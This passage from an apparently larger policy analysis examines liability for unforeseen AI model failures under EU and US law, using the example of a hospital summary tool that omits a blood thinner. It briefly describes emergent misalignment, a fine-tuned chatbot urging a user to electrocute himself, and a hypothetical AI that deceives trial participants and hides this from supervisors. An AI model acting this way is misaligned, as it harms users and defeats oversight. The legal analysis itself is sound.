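Another presumption applies if proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity. The patient then has to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely. Under the preamble, a claimant doesn't have to describe an AI system's characteristics to establish this difficulty. This helps patients a good deal, since even the developer may be unable to explain why its model dropped a drug.

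The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If the hospital kept the extract and the drug was never in it, the developer has a good rebuttal. Which company has to pay may therefore depend on the hospital's records of extracts, drafts and model versions.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance.

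The directive's test is whether the defect could have been discovered, even if its trigger could not. The inability to list a model's failure modes matters most for this test, because almost any failure with a new trigger might look undiscoverable if the trigger were what counted. If the defect is a tendency to leave out medicines, the hospital's pharmacist discovered it by checking 2,000 drafts, and the developer could have done the same.

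Emergent misalignment is a harder case. Suppose the new rules had applied in 2024, and a company had fine-tuned a model on insecure code and sold it as a chatbot, which then told a customer to electrocute himself. The company would argue that no researcher had yet described the effect. The customer's family would answer that the company could have discovered it with existing methods, by asking the chatbot a few dozen ordinary questions.

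The family seems to have the better argument, because the defence depends on what people could have discovered, and this failure was common enough to find without new science. But that argument weakens as failures get rarer. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million answers, a tester would need about 30 million answers and some way of recognising the failure among them. A court might accept that nobody could have discovered such a defect in practice. It might also decide that a product with such a low failure rate wasn't defective.

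The defence also depends on how long the manufacturer keeps control of the product. The directive counts the ability to supply updates as control, so a developer that runs its model behind an API stays in control while customers use it. If researchers publish the problem in March and the patient is injured in June, the developer probably can't rely on what people knew at launch.

Two patients with the same injury from the same undiscoverable defect could also get different results in different member states, because the directive lets each state remove the defence. States can keep existing national rules that do so, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

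### Fine-tuning as a substantial modification

If an organisation substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service, it becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of one or increases the risk.

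This definition fits general-purpose models poorly. If a developer stated in its risk assessment that customers might fine-tune the model for any purpose, then, read literally, the developer foresaw every change, and no customer's modification would be substantial. A developer that wrote a narrow assessment could more easily pass liability to its customers, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

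Liability also depends on how the software company fine-tunes the model, because a manufacturer's control includes modifications that it authorises or consents to. If the company uses the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer has presumably consented and can't easily deny responsibility for the result. If the company downloads the weights and trains them on its own computers, the developer can more plausibly argue that the modification was outside its control, though a licence that permits modification might count as consent.

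A company that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the damage relates to a part the modification didn't affect. This is straightforward if the company replaced a car's brakes and the damage relates to the original steering column. But a model isn't divided into separate parts in this way. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on code changed answers about human relationships, so a company that fine-tuned a model on discharge summaries would struggle to prove that it had left any relevant part of the model unchanged.

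An update can also count as a substantial modification, in which case the directive treats the product as new from the date of the update. A summary tool that a hospital bought in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules when its model changes.

### National law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany is preparing to replace its 1989 product liability act. Its government adopted a bill on 17 December 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026), and the bill was still going through parliament in June. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), the bill had its first reading on 4 March 2026 and is planned to take effect on the EU's deadline. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company,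 although courts should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

The directive requires the same rules in every member state, apart from permitted exceptions such as the one for undiscoverable defects. But it doesn't cover negligence, so a patient's claim against a hospital that only bought and used the tool depends on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. As Teichmann describes it, a court would have presumed causation if a company broke a rule in the AI Act designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so patients still have to prove their claims under ordinary national rules.

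### Google as an alleged component maker

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts are still deciding how to apply it to AI. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned Character.AI, an app in which users talk to chatbots that imitate characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after using it heavily. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, as well as its two founders and Google, where the founders had developed the language model LaMDA.

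In its May 2025 order, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was deciding whether the case could continue, so it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

The court took the rule on components from Florida case law and section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law. A component maker is liable for harm from a finished product if a defect in the component caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration created a defect in the product that caused the harm.

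The court said Google wouldn't have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's specialised computer chips. The court found these allegations were enough for the claim to continue. A Google spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

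The case is a weak guide to how an ordinary model developer would fare. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes an unusually close relationship between Google and the start-up, with Google later licensing its technology and hiring back key engineers. The court contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a seat maker in an earlier case, which had worked with the carmaker Saturn on the seats' design but hadn't substantially participated in putting them into the car. A developer that sells the same API to thousands of customers looks more like the seat maker.

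The patient could still argue that the model itself was defective, even if the developer had no part in designing the summary tool. But a developer that helps a customer write instructions and test the tool may increase its legal exposure. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to withhold help that could make the tool safer.

The order also distinguishes an app's design from the ideas it expresses. Courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products, and the court let Garcia's product claims continue only so far as they concerned the app's design, including its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms. A patient suing over a discharge summary would face the same difficulty, because the summary consists of words. The patient would probably be safer claiming that the software let clinicians sign summaries without first comparing them with the pharmacy's list. That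 claim concerns design, and the patient wouldn't have to know why the model dropped the drug.

A developer's knowledge can count against it. Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. The court relied on allegations that Google's researchers had reported dangers in LaMDA. This kind of claim might discourage developers from investigating, but under the EU directive a developer's own ignorance is no defence.

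The court won't decide whether Google supplied a component unless Garcia's case is reopened. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) reported in January that the companies had agreed to settle five cases, including hers. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed her lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Dawn reported that the terms weren't disclosed, so the settlement doesn't show how the two companies divided the cost.

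### California's law on autonomous AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from claiming as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) announced the law, known as AB 316, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

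The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. It doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't liable before, and the patient still has to prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A developer can't argue that the model, rather than the company, caused the harm, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the model did. For an unlisted failure, that defense may protect the developer almost as well.

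The law also applies to both developer and deployer without dividing liability between them. Defendants can introduce evidence of other people's comparative fault, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. The hospital can therefore argue that the developer was at fault for the omission, and the developer can respond that the hospital should have caught it.

### What contracts change

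A contract usually can't take away an injured patient's rights, because the patient never signed it. The EU directive expressly prevents a company from limiting its liability to the injured person by contract. But contracts can change which business finally bears the cost.

Developers' standard terms have tended to put liability on customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (October 2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is", gave no warranty of quality or accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damages. Most capped any remaining liability at the price paid or a sum of $200 or less. Anthropic's terms went furthest, requiring business customers to cover its losses (indemnify it) from nearly any claim connected with their use of its API, even if the customers had broken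 no rule.

The institute was arguing for stronger legal duties on developers, and it looked at published terms, which a large customer might have been able to renegotiate. Those terms are also three years old, so the hospital has to check the contract it is offered. Four kinds of clause matter most in the case of the missing medicine.

| Clause | What the hospital should check | Effect on the case |
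|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Does the developer promise any level of accuracy, or only access to the model? | Without a promise, an omission may not breach the contract |
| Liability cap | How high is it, and does it cover injury claims? | It may limit what the customer can recover from the developer |
| Indemnity | Who reimburses whom, and for which claims? | The customer may have to repay the developer's damages |
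| Excluded uses | Do the terms forbid medical use? | Drafting summaries could breach the contract and trigger an indemnity |

A developer whose terms exclude medical use may still be liable to patients. Under the EU directive, foreseeable use includes lawful and readily predictable behaviour as well as the use a manufacturer intends. If the developer knows that hospitals use its model for patient records, the exclusion may not make that use unforeseeable.

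### Who pays for the missing blood thinner

Suppose the patient's losses come to €900,000. The drug was in the extract, but the model left it out of the draft. The clinician signed the draft, and the family doctor didn't renew the prescription. The hospital bought the tool from a software company, which pays the developer €40,000 a year for access to the model.

If the tool reached the EU market after 9 December 2026, the patient could sue the software company, the developer or both. The patient would have a good chance of establishing the defect and the causal link by presumption. The software company couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the clinician or the family doctor, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for the acts of third parties. The developer would have a complete defence if it proved that the defect came from the design of the company's tool, for example from instructions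 that limited every summary to one page. Otherwise, the patient could collect the full €900,000 from either business.

The business that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. Suppose a court would assign €600,000 of the loss to the developer and €300,000 to the software company. The table shows how different contracts could change this split, if their terms are enforceable.

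| Contract between developer and software company | Whom the patient sues | Software company bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terms on liability | Either | €300,000 | €600,000 |
| Developer's liability to its customer capped at €40,000 | Software company | €860,000 | €40,000 |
| The same cap | Developer | €300,000 | €600,000 |
| Software company indemnifies developer against all claims | Either | €900,000 | Nothing |
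| The same indemnity, but the company has only €200,000 | Developer | €200,000 | €700,000 |

The patient receives €900,000 in every row. With a cap alone, how the loss is divided depends on whom the patient sues, because the cap limits what the developer owes its customer but not what it owes the patient. An indemnity protects the developer only as far as its customer can pay.

The cap and the indemnity may not be enforceable. To encourage innovation, the directive expressly allows a manufacturer to waive its right to recover from a small software supplier. It has no equivalent provision for large developers. A software company could argue that large developers therefore can't limit these claims by contract, while the developer would say that national law decides the matter.

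The hospital may also have to pay. It isn't a manufacturer in this example, but the patient could sue it for negligence under national law. Its defence would be stronger if it could show that it had tested the tool, compared medicines with the pharmacy's list and measured how many omissions its clinicians caught.

In the United States, the hospital would probably be the easiest party to sue. The patient could argue that the clinician failed to use ordinary care when signing an incomplete summary, and wouldn't have to prove that the software was a product or that the model was a component. A California hospital couldn't defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously, but it could argue that the software company and the developer were also at fault. A claim against the developer would raise the questions that the settlement in *Garcia* left open, such as whether supplying a standard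 model through an API makes a company a component maker.

Whatever compensation the patient received, the hospital's pharmacists might also have to recheck 60,000 old summaries for similar omissions, which would take 5,000 hours at five minutes each. The hospital could not claim for this work under the EU directive, which compensates only individuals. American courts are also generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases. The hospital would have to rely on its contract with the software company, and if the company had supplied the tool "as is", the hospital would probably have to pay for the work itself.

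## Proposals for allocating the cost of unforeseen failures

A regulator can order a developer to test for every failure on a list, but not for failures that nobody has thought of. A developer that had to pay for every injury its model caused would save money by preventing any of them, including those caused by failures not on the list. This incentive is the main attraction of using liability to govern AI models.

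*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats the risk from AI as an externality, a cost that a business imposes on others without paying for it. Governments can tax some externalities, such as carbon emissions, because they know roughly how much harm each ton does. A tax on AI risk would be hard to set because nobody can say how much danger a particular decision by an AI developer adds. But Weil expects injuries from AI to be easier to trace to particular companies than injuries from climate change, so courts could make those companies pay afterwards.

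Suppose a developer's model serves 100 hospitals like the one in the example, and their signed summaries contain a total of 200 serious errors a year. If one error in ten leads to an injury costing €900,000, the injuries cost €18 million a year. A developer that had to pay for all of them would gain from a €3 million search for unknown triggers if it expected the search to prevent a third of the injuries, saving €6 million. It wouldn't have to know in advance what the search would find.

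### Four premises and their weaknesses

The argument depends on four premises:

1. The party that pays can reduce the risk.
2. Courts can identify that party as responsible.
3. It has enough money to pay.
4. It expects injured people to sue.

If all four are true, the party has a financial reason to look for failures that nobody has listed.

The first premise is only partly true of anyone in the supply chain. Williams and colleagues point out that developers and the customers who modify their models control different aspects of a model. Still, the premise requires only that the payer can do something useful. For example, a developer can refuse to sell its model for medical use, and a hospital can add a guard or stop using the tool.

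When a discharge summary causes harm, the responsible party is fairly easy to identify if the hospital keeps its extracts and drafts. Identifying that party can be impossible when the harm comes through competition between developers. In Weil's example, Meta releases a model's weights, Chinese companies learn from them, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. He accepts that no court could plausibly hold Meta liable.

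For ordinary errors, the fourth premise looks weakest. If people trace only one injury in 20 back to a summary, the developer in the example pays €900,000 a year instead of €18 million. Preventing a third of the injuries then saves it only €300,000, so the €3 million search loses money. In principle a court could correct this by multiplying each award by 20, but it would have to know how many injuries had gone untraced.

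The third premise fails for the largest disasters. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a threat to make it pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe is little worse than a threat to bankrupt it. Weil's solution is to charge for the risk of such a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

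0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, as well as the $100,000.

Weil admits that this would be hard to achieve. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to make them a high multiple of compensation. Here the multiple is 200. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates before anyone has seen the system fail. That is a fair reply, but a jury that put the chance at 0.02 per cent instead would award a tenth as much, and it's hard to see what evidence could show which figure was right. Weil also acknowledges that the scheme depends on small accidents happening first.

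### Strict liability for developers

American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. In Weil's example from *Your AI Breaks It?*, a passer-by hit by rubble from a dynamite blast can claim compensation however careful the blaster was. He would treat the development of the most advanced AI models in much the same way.

He prefers strict liability to negligence for two reasons. First, courts wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Second, negligence would require developers only to take well-established precautions, so it wouldn't reward them for discovering new ones. The second reason matters more for unforeseen failures, because there can be no established precaution against a particular failure that nobody has imagined.

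The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill. The bill would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only if they caused catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. Deployers would be exempt, and contracts that made them cover a frontier developer's losses would be void.

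One patient's stroke would fall far below this threshold. But the bill's threshold applies to harm over any 12-month period as well as in a single event, so a model that caused 100 deaths across hundreds of hospitals in a year might qualify, though someone would have to add up the deaths from all the hospitals.

The rule for released weights is weaker. For five years after release, a developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from any later use or modified version, but only if the harm was "reasonably foreseeable". This limit is understandable, since a developer loses control of weights that other people have downloaded. But victims could again have to argue about what the developer should have foreseen, which strict liability was meant to avoid.

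Critics of strict liability worry that it could keep useful products off the market. The developer of a good medical model receives only part of the benefit, because patients and hospitals also gain. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it may withdraw a model that does more good than harm. Weil would address this through grants, tax credits and prizes for beneficial work, since excusing developers from paying for injuries is a poorly targeted subsidy. This approach works only if governments fund these incentives.

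Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection, that strict liability could make patients pay twice for overlapping insurance. Many people already have insurance that covers some of their losses from an injury. Under strict liability, developers would insure against many of the same losses and could pass the cost on through their prices. Geistfeld argues that patients would be worse off unless they valued the extra safety more than the extra insurance cost them. For the missing blood thinner, this depends on how many strokes the rule would prevent, which nobody knows.

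### Negligence and a duty to test

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence liability. He thinks its flexibility suits models that people can use for almost anything, and that it takes better account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people.

His proposed "malfunction doctrine" would change the rule in a way that helps with unforeseen failures. A patient could take a case to a jury without separate evidence of carelessness if a model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance, or behaved much as a person would in committing a crime or deliberate wrong. A patient whose summary left out a drug that was plainly in the extract might meet this test. The patient wouldn't have to identify which precaution the developer had failed to take, though the developer could still try to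 persuade the jury that it had been careful.

Legislators could also require developers to test for unknown failures and disclose the results. A court would then ask whether the developer had searched properly, instead of whether it should have foreseen the particular failure. The hospital's pharmacist found omissions by checking 2,000 drafts, so a developer that sold its model for discharge summaries without checking any would probably be in breach. But the duty would give a careful developer no reason to search further than the law requires. Someone would also have to decide how much searching is enough, which brings back part of the difficulty that strict liability avoids.

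### The cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For discharge summaries, that party would vary from one failure to the next.

| What went wrong | Who could probably have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The model leaves drugs out of long records for every customer | The developer, because one correction protects them all |
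| The model misses a drug listed under an unfamiliar brand name | The software company, by adding the generic name to each extract |
| The hosting firm compresses the model without telling anyone | The hosting firm |
| A clinician signs a draft without reading it | The hospital |

In the second row, the fault is in the model, but the developer shouldn't necessarily pay, because teaching a model every brand name could cost far more than looking the names up in a list.

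Nobody knows beforehand which party will be responsible for an unforeseen failure. Each can hope that the next one will be somebody else's, so all of them have less incentive to search for failures. In later work with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi asked instead who was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. That question is easier to answer in advance. A developer is best placed to discover failures that occur across many customers, and a hospital is best placed to discover those that depend on its own records and staff. A legislature could use this division as the default for failures that no contract mentions.

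Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing duties between developers and deployers: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. He uses them to allocate duties under the EU AI Act, not damages, but one could also use them to decide who should pay. In the case of the missing blood thinner, the principles don't identify a single party who should pay. The developer controls the model, the software company controls its instructions, and the hospital controls the clinicians who sign the summaries. All three benefit from the tool. The developer is best able to change the model, but the hospital is best able to compare summaries with the pharmacy's list.

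The principle of control can also support either reducing or keeping the developer's responsibility for open models. Teichmann attributes the Act's lighter duties for models with freely released weights to the developer's loss of control over how people use them. The Future of Life Institute's bill would still hold the developer liable for five years after release. Both positions are reasonable if control means different things in each, since the developer can't control a model that somebody has downloaded but did control the decision to release it.

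### Paying first and recovering later

EU product liability law already uses joint liability with recourse, so an injured person can collect full compensation from any responsible business, and the businesses then divide the cost among themselves. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply the same rule among developers, with each one's share depending on how much it contributed to the harm. This rule suits failures that nobody can explain, because the injured person doesn't have to wait while the businesses argue about the cause. But a business that can pay may have to cover the share of one that can't.

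*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) discusses an arrangement in which every leading developer would pay a share of the damage from a catastrophe caused by any one of them. US nuclear operators already have an arrangement of this kind, under which an accident at one reactor can lead to a charge on all of them. Sharing the damage would give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety. However, a careful developer might fairly object to paying for a careless one, and its own precautions would reduce only part of its bill.

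Another option is to make the deployer, such as a hospital, pay first when a failure harms someone. The patient knows which hospital treated them but may never have heard of the model's developer. The hospital also decides whether the tool is good enough for patients. If it had to pay first, it would have a strong reason to demand failure rates, a promise of accuracy and the right to recover its losses. A single hospital usually can't get such terms from a large developer, so it might end up paying for failures it couldn't prevent. The rule would work better if legislators also banned the contract terms that now block recovery, or if hospitals bought tools together.

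The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would put more of the burden on developers. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court on grounds such as defective design and inadequate warnings. A deployer would take on a developer's liability mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability to deployers. Under the bill, the patient in the example could avoid the argument about whether software is a product, but might still have to argue about foreseeability, since American courts often ask whether a different design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

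### Legal protection for verified models

Legislators could limit liability, rather than add to it, for companies that let independent experts examine their models. California considered a strong form of this in SB 813. Under the March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), anyone sued for an injury could escape liability by showing that a private body had certified the model, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

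The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from either the company or the developer. The committee also warned that deployers would have a reason not to examine a certified model, since knowing its dangers might later make their conduct look intentional. It added that no certification process can anticipate every risk of a complex AI system. This last point is the strongest objection to immunity when nobody can list a model's failures, because certifiers can check only for the failures they think of, and a developer with complete immunity has no financial reason to look for others.

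Legislators weakened the protection and then removed it. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which a patient could rebut with evidence. By the following summer, the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The legislature dropped the commission too.

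The governor signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, as reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. Developers and deployers don't have to hire one. Failing to meet a standard under the law doesn't by itself make a company liable, and having had an audit doesn't protect it from liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

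A developer could tell a California jury that an independent organisation had audited its model, and a patient suing the developer could reply that the auditors had looked at cyberattacks and never tested discharge summaries. The law leaves most of the developer's incentive to search for failures in place, and it gives developers only a modest reason to pay for an audit, so few may do so.

Weil's main criticism of verification concerns who pays the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and agencies competed by being lenient. California's law forbids verifiers from accepting payment that depends on the result, but lets the companies they assess pay them at market rates. The ban removes the most direct pressure, but a verifier that wants to be hired again may still hesitate to fail a large customer.

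According to Weil, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot programme in which the state can approve up to five verifiers. Weil reports that certification in Connecticut would help a company in court but not protect it completely.

### Pricing a risk without a loss history

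Weil would rather have insurers verify the models. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and insurers, who would have to pay for mistakes, would inspect the models. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, stress that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. A developer that doesn't have to pay for injuries has little reason to insure against them.

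Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but there are few for new AI models. Weil argues that insurers only need a price at which they are willing to provide cover. They insured satellites before there was any record of losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. They could base a model's premium on how much computing power went into training it, how it performed in tests and how widely customers use it, and charge more where the evidence was poor.

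Suppose an insurer thinks the chance of a €10 million claim next year is between 0.1 and 2 per cent. To be safe, it uses the higher figure and charges €200,000, before adding its costs and profit. If the developer then shares item-level test results that narrow the range to between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent, the insurer can charge €60,000. The developer saves €140,000 a year by disclosing its results, even though the model hasn't changed.

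Policies usually last a year, so the insurer can adjust the price as the model changes. Weil suggests a new assessment after a major change, such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights.

### Many claims from one model

An insurer can normally rely on its customers having accidents at different times. Suppose it covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a €1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about ten a year, and more than 20 less than once in 500 years. It can therefore operate safely with a few tens of millions of euros in reserve.

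Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals use the same model, and the danger is a bad update that affects them all. Each hospital still has a 1 per cent chance of a claim each year, and the average cost is still €10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other year there are 1,000, costing €1 billion. Premiums of €10 million a year would take a century to cover that, and the bad update could come in the first year.

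The insurer could cap what it pays for failures of any one model, or pass some of the risk to other insurers. It could also seek customers that use different models, but this would reduce its risk less than it seems, because leading models share many of their errors. A failure in one model would usually affect some of the hospitals using it, but not all, because hospitals have different instructions and safeguards. The insurer would need to know how different these are, and few hospitals could tell it.

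Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses for 2026 that exclude injuries arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. A hospital should check its existing insurance for such exclusions before relying on it to cover the summary tool.

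Other insurers sell cover for AI. Weil notes that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London now back policies for losses from chatbot errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for AI agents to its own audit standard, AIUC-1. A hospital could learn from such an audit which safeguards an agent has, but it would learn the agent's failure rate on summaries only if the auditors had measured it.

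An insurer, like a developer, can't pay out more than it owns. Weil accepts that premiums would therefore not reflect extreme catastrophes, and suggests government support above a certain level of loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic rather than routine risks, designed to encourage a specialised insurer or a mutual, which is owned by its customers. He would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that paid its own subsidiary wouldn't have transferred the risk. A scheme limited to catastrophes wouldn't help the patient with a stroke, whose case depends on ordinary commercial insurance.

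### When it pays not to look

All these rules affect what developers find out about their models and what they tell deployers. Suppose a model has an undiscovered trigger that will cause €5 million of injuries. The developer could find it for €200,000 and correct it for €1 million. The table assumes that everyone injured sues and that the developer has no other reason to find or correct the trigger.

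| Rule | Cost to the developer of not looking | Cost of looking and correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the court decides that nobody could have foreseen the failure | Nothing | €1.2 million |
| Negligence, if the court decides that a careful developer would have looked | €5 million | €1.2 million |
| Strict liability | €5 million | €1.2 million |
| Complete immunity for certified models | Nothing | €1.2 million |
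| Liability on the deployer alone | Nothing, unless the deployer can recover its losses | €1.2 million |

The first row shows how knowledge of a fault can create liability. If the developer looks for the trigger, finds it and does nothing, it can no longer claim that the failure was unforeseeable, and it may owe the full €5 million. This gives it a reason not to look. Strict liability removes this incentive, since the developer owes the same amount whether or not it knew.

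This proposal doesn't remove developers' reason to keep quiet about failures, because a patient still has to show that the model caused the injury, and an internal report about omitted drugs would help the patient do so. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and doubts that any change to the liability rules can adequately solve this. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, describes a related problem he calls "algorithmic defensive design". A developer of medical AI can design both the advice its system gives and the record on which a court will later rely. For example, it might keep a clinician's signature but not the draft they signed, so that the record would show a human decision and no trace of the model's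 mistake.

The rules also give developers different reasons to warn deployers. A developer that shares liability with its customers benefits when those customers add safeguards, so it has a reason to tell them where the model is weak. If only deployers are liable, the developer will tell them only what it must to keep their business. If insurance is mandatory, the developer has a reason to show its test results to the insurer, but a deployer such as a hospital would not see them unless the insurer passed them on. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would hold them liable for false ones.

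In the case of the missing blood thinner, the best of these options seems to be strict liability for defects in the model, together with negligence liability for the hospital's own mistakes. The developer would have a reason to look for faults that no regulator had named, and the hospital would still have a reason to check its summaries. Legislators would have to address the developer's incentive to keep quiet about faults separately. American federal courts already stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Legislators could give the same protection to prompt warnings to customers, and penalize developers that knew of a serious fault and didn't warn them.
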